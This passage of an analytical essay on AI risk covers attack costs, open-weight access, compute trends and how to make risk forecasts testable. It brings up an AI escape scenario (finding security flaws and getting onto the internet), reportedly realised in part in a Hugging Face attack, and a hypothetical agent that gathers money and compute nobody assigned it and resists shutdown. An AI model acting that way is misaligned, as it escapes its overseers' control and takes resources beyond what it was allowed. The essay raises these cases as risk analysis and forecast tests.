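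Price is already hardly a barrier to some attacks. At $168 for a successful run on Zero Energy, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 successful runs. If costs fell fourfold each year, the same sum would pay for about 380,000 three years from now. The main barrier is control over access. Developers restrict their models, but open-weight models of similar ability follow about four to six months later. Once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

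The number of people with access can matter more than any further gain in the model's ability. Suppose that one user in a million would attempt a serious attack each year. If a company limited the model to 10,000 approved users, there would be one attempt per century, compared with ten a year if 10 million people could run an open version of the same model. The rate is invented, and most attempts would fail, but the thousandfold increase comes entirely from access.

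A slowdown might allow some extra time to prepare for abilities that AI has not yet reached. If open developers stay as far behind the frontier in effective compute as they are now, a slowdown would lengthen their lag from about five months to about 17. If the frontier stopped completely, they would catch up. A longer lag would come too late for today's cyberattack abilities, which open models may match during 2027, before compute growth is likely to slow.

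Defenders also benefit from falling prices, so the danger from a fixed level of AI capability doesn't have to keep growing. Software companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Genewein and colleagues expect both sides to increase their use of AI dramatically, and think competing may require the best models available. If so, an attacker with a cheap older model will do badly against a well-funded target, but may do better against the many hospitals and small companies that are slow to install fixes. The balance may be worse for biological weapons, because human immune systems can't be updated remotely like software.

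A different danger arises if AI is missing an idea rather than compute, because chips would keep accumulating while researchers looked for it. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, there would be almost 60 times as much in 2040 as in 2030, and developers could apply the idea at very large scale as soon as they found it. Bostrom suggested that a single insight might produce superintelligence in one leap. Thorstad rightly objects that he gave no evidence for this, but a large stock of chips would make such a leap more dangerous if it happened. A late threshold could then come with less warning than an early one, and the extra years would have done little to prepare people for it.

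### Whether proponents can always move the date

If AI hasn't disempowered anyone by 2030, people who expected it to can move the date to 2035, and then to 2045. Critics conclude that the risk argument can't be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opposing opinions about AI risk into separate claims, traces one dispute to whether the argument can be tested. A critic it calls Marc says that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI system becomes aware of its surroundings, finds security flaws and gets onto the internet.

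That scenario was testable, and parts of it happened in the Hugging Face attack, which confirmed that such an escape is possible. But Yudkowsky treated the escape as the critical moment, and the world recovered from this one, which is evidence against the idea that disaster must follow quickly.

The charge that forecasters endlessly postpone their dates is mostly unfair, judging by how the forecasts have changed. Cotra's median date has moved earlier, and the AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later. Forecasters who only wanted to protect a theory would have no reason to move their dates earlier.

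The charge is much stronger against the claim that catastrophe is possible at some time, because no number of quiet years could refute it. Nobody should use that claim to justify urgent action. A forecast with a date and a probability can be tested, but only if the forecaster says beforehand what a miss would change:

| Commitment made in advance | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|
| Name the ability and the test that will show AI has it | "We meant a higher threshold" |
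| State the forecast in effective compute as well as years | "Chips ran short", when compute grew as expected |
| Say how far a miss will lower the probability | "The date has moved, but we are just as sure" |
| Let outsiders decide whether the forecast came true | "It nearly happened" |

The second commitment distinguishes a fair reason for delay from an excuse. In the preceding section, a forecaster who was undecided among three ranges cut the weight on the shortest from 33% to 19% after effective compute grew by 3.2 orders of magnitude without AI crossing the threshold. If a chip shortage limits that growth to two orders of magnitude, AI has had less chance to cross the threshold, so the weight should fall only to 26%. The forecaster may postpone the date in both cases but must also become more doubtful of the shortest range, considerably more so if compute grew as expected.

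Critics should make commitments of the same kind, since they too can shift the threshold by deciding that each new ability was never the dangerous one. Someone who thinks bottlenecks will prevent recursive improvement could, for example, agree to change their mind if capability kept rising at its present rate for two years while the leading laboratories' compute grew only 1.5-fold a year. Someone who doubts that AI will seek power could agree to reconsider if an agent outside a test gathered money and computing power that nobody had assigned to it, then resisted efforts to shut it down.
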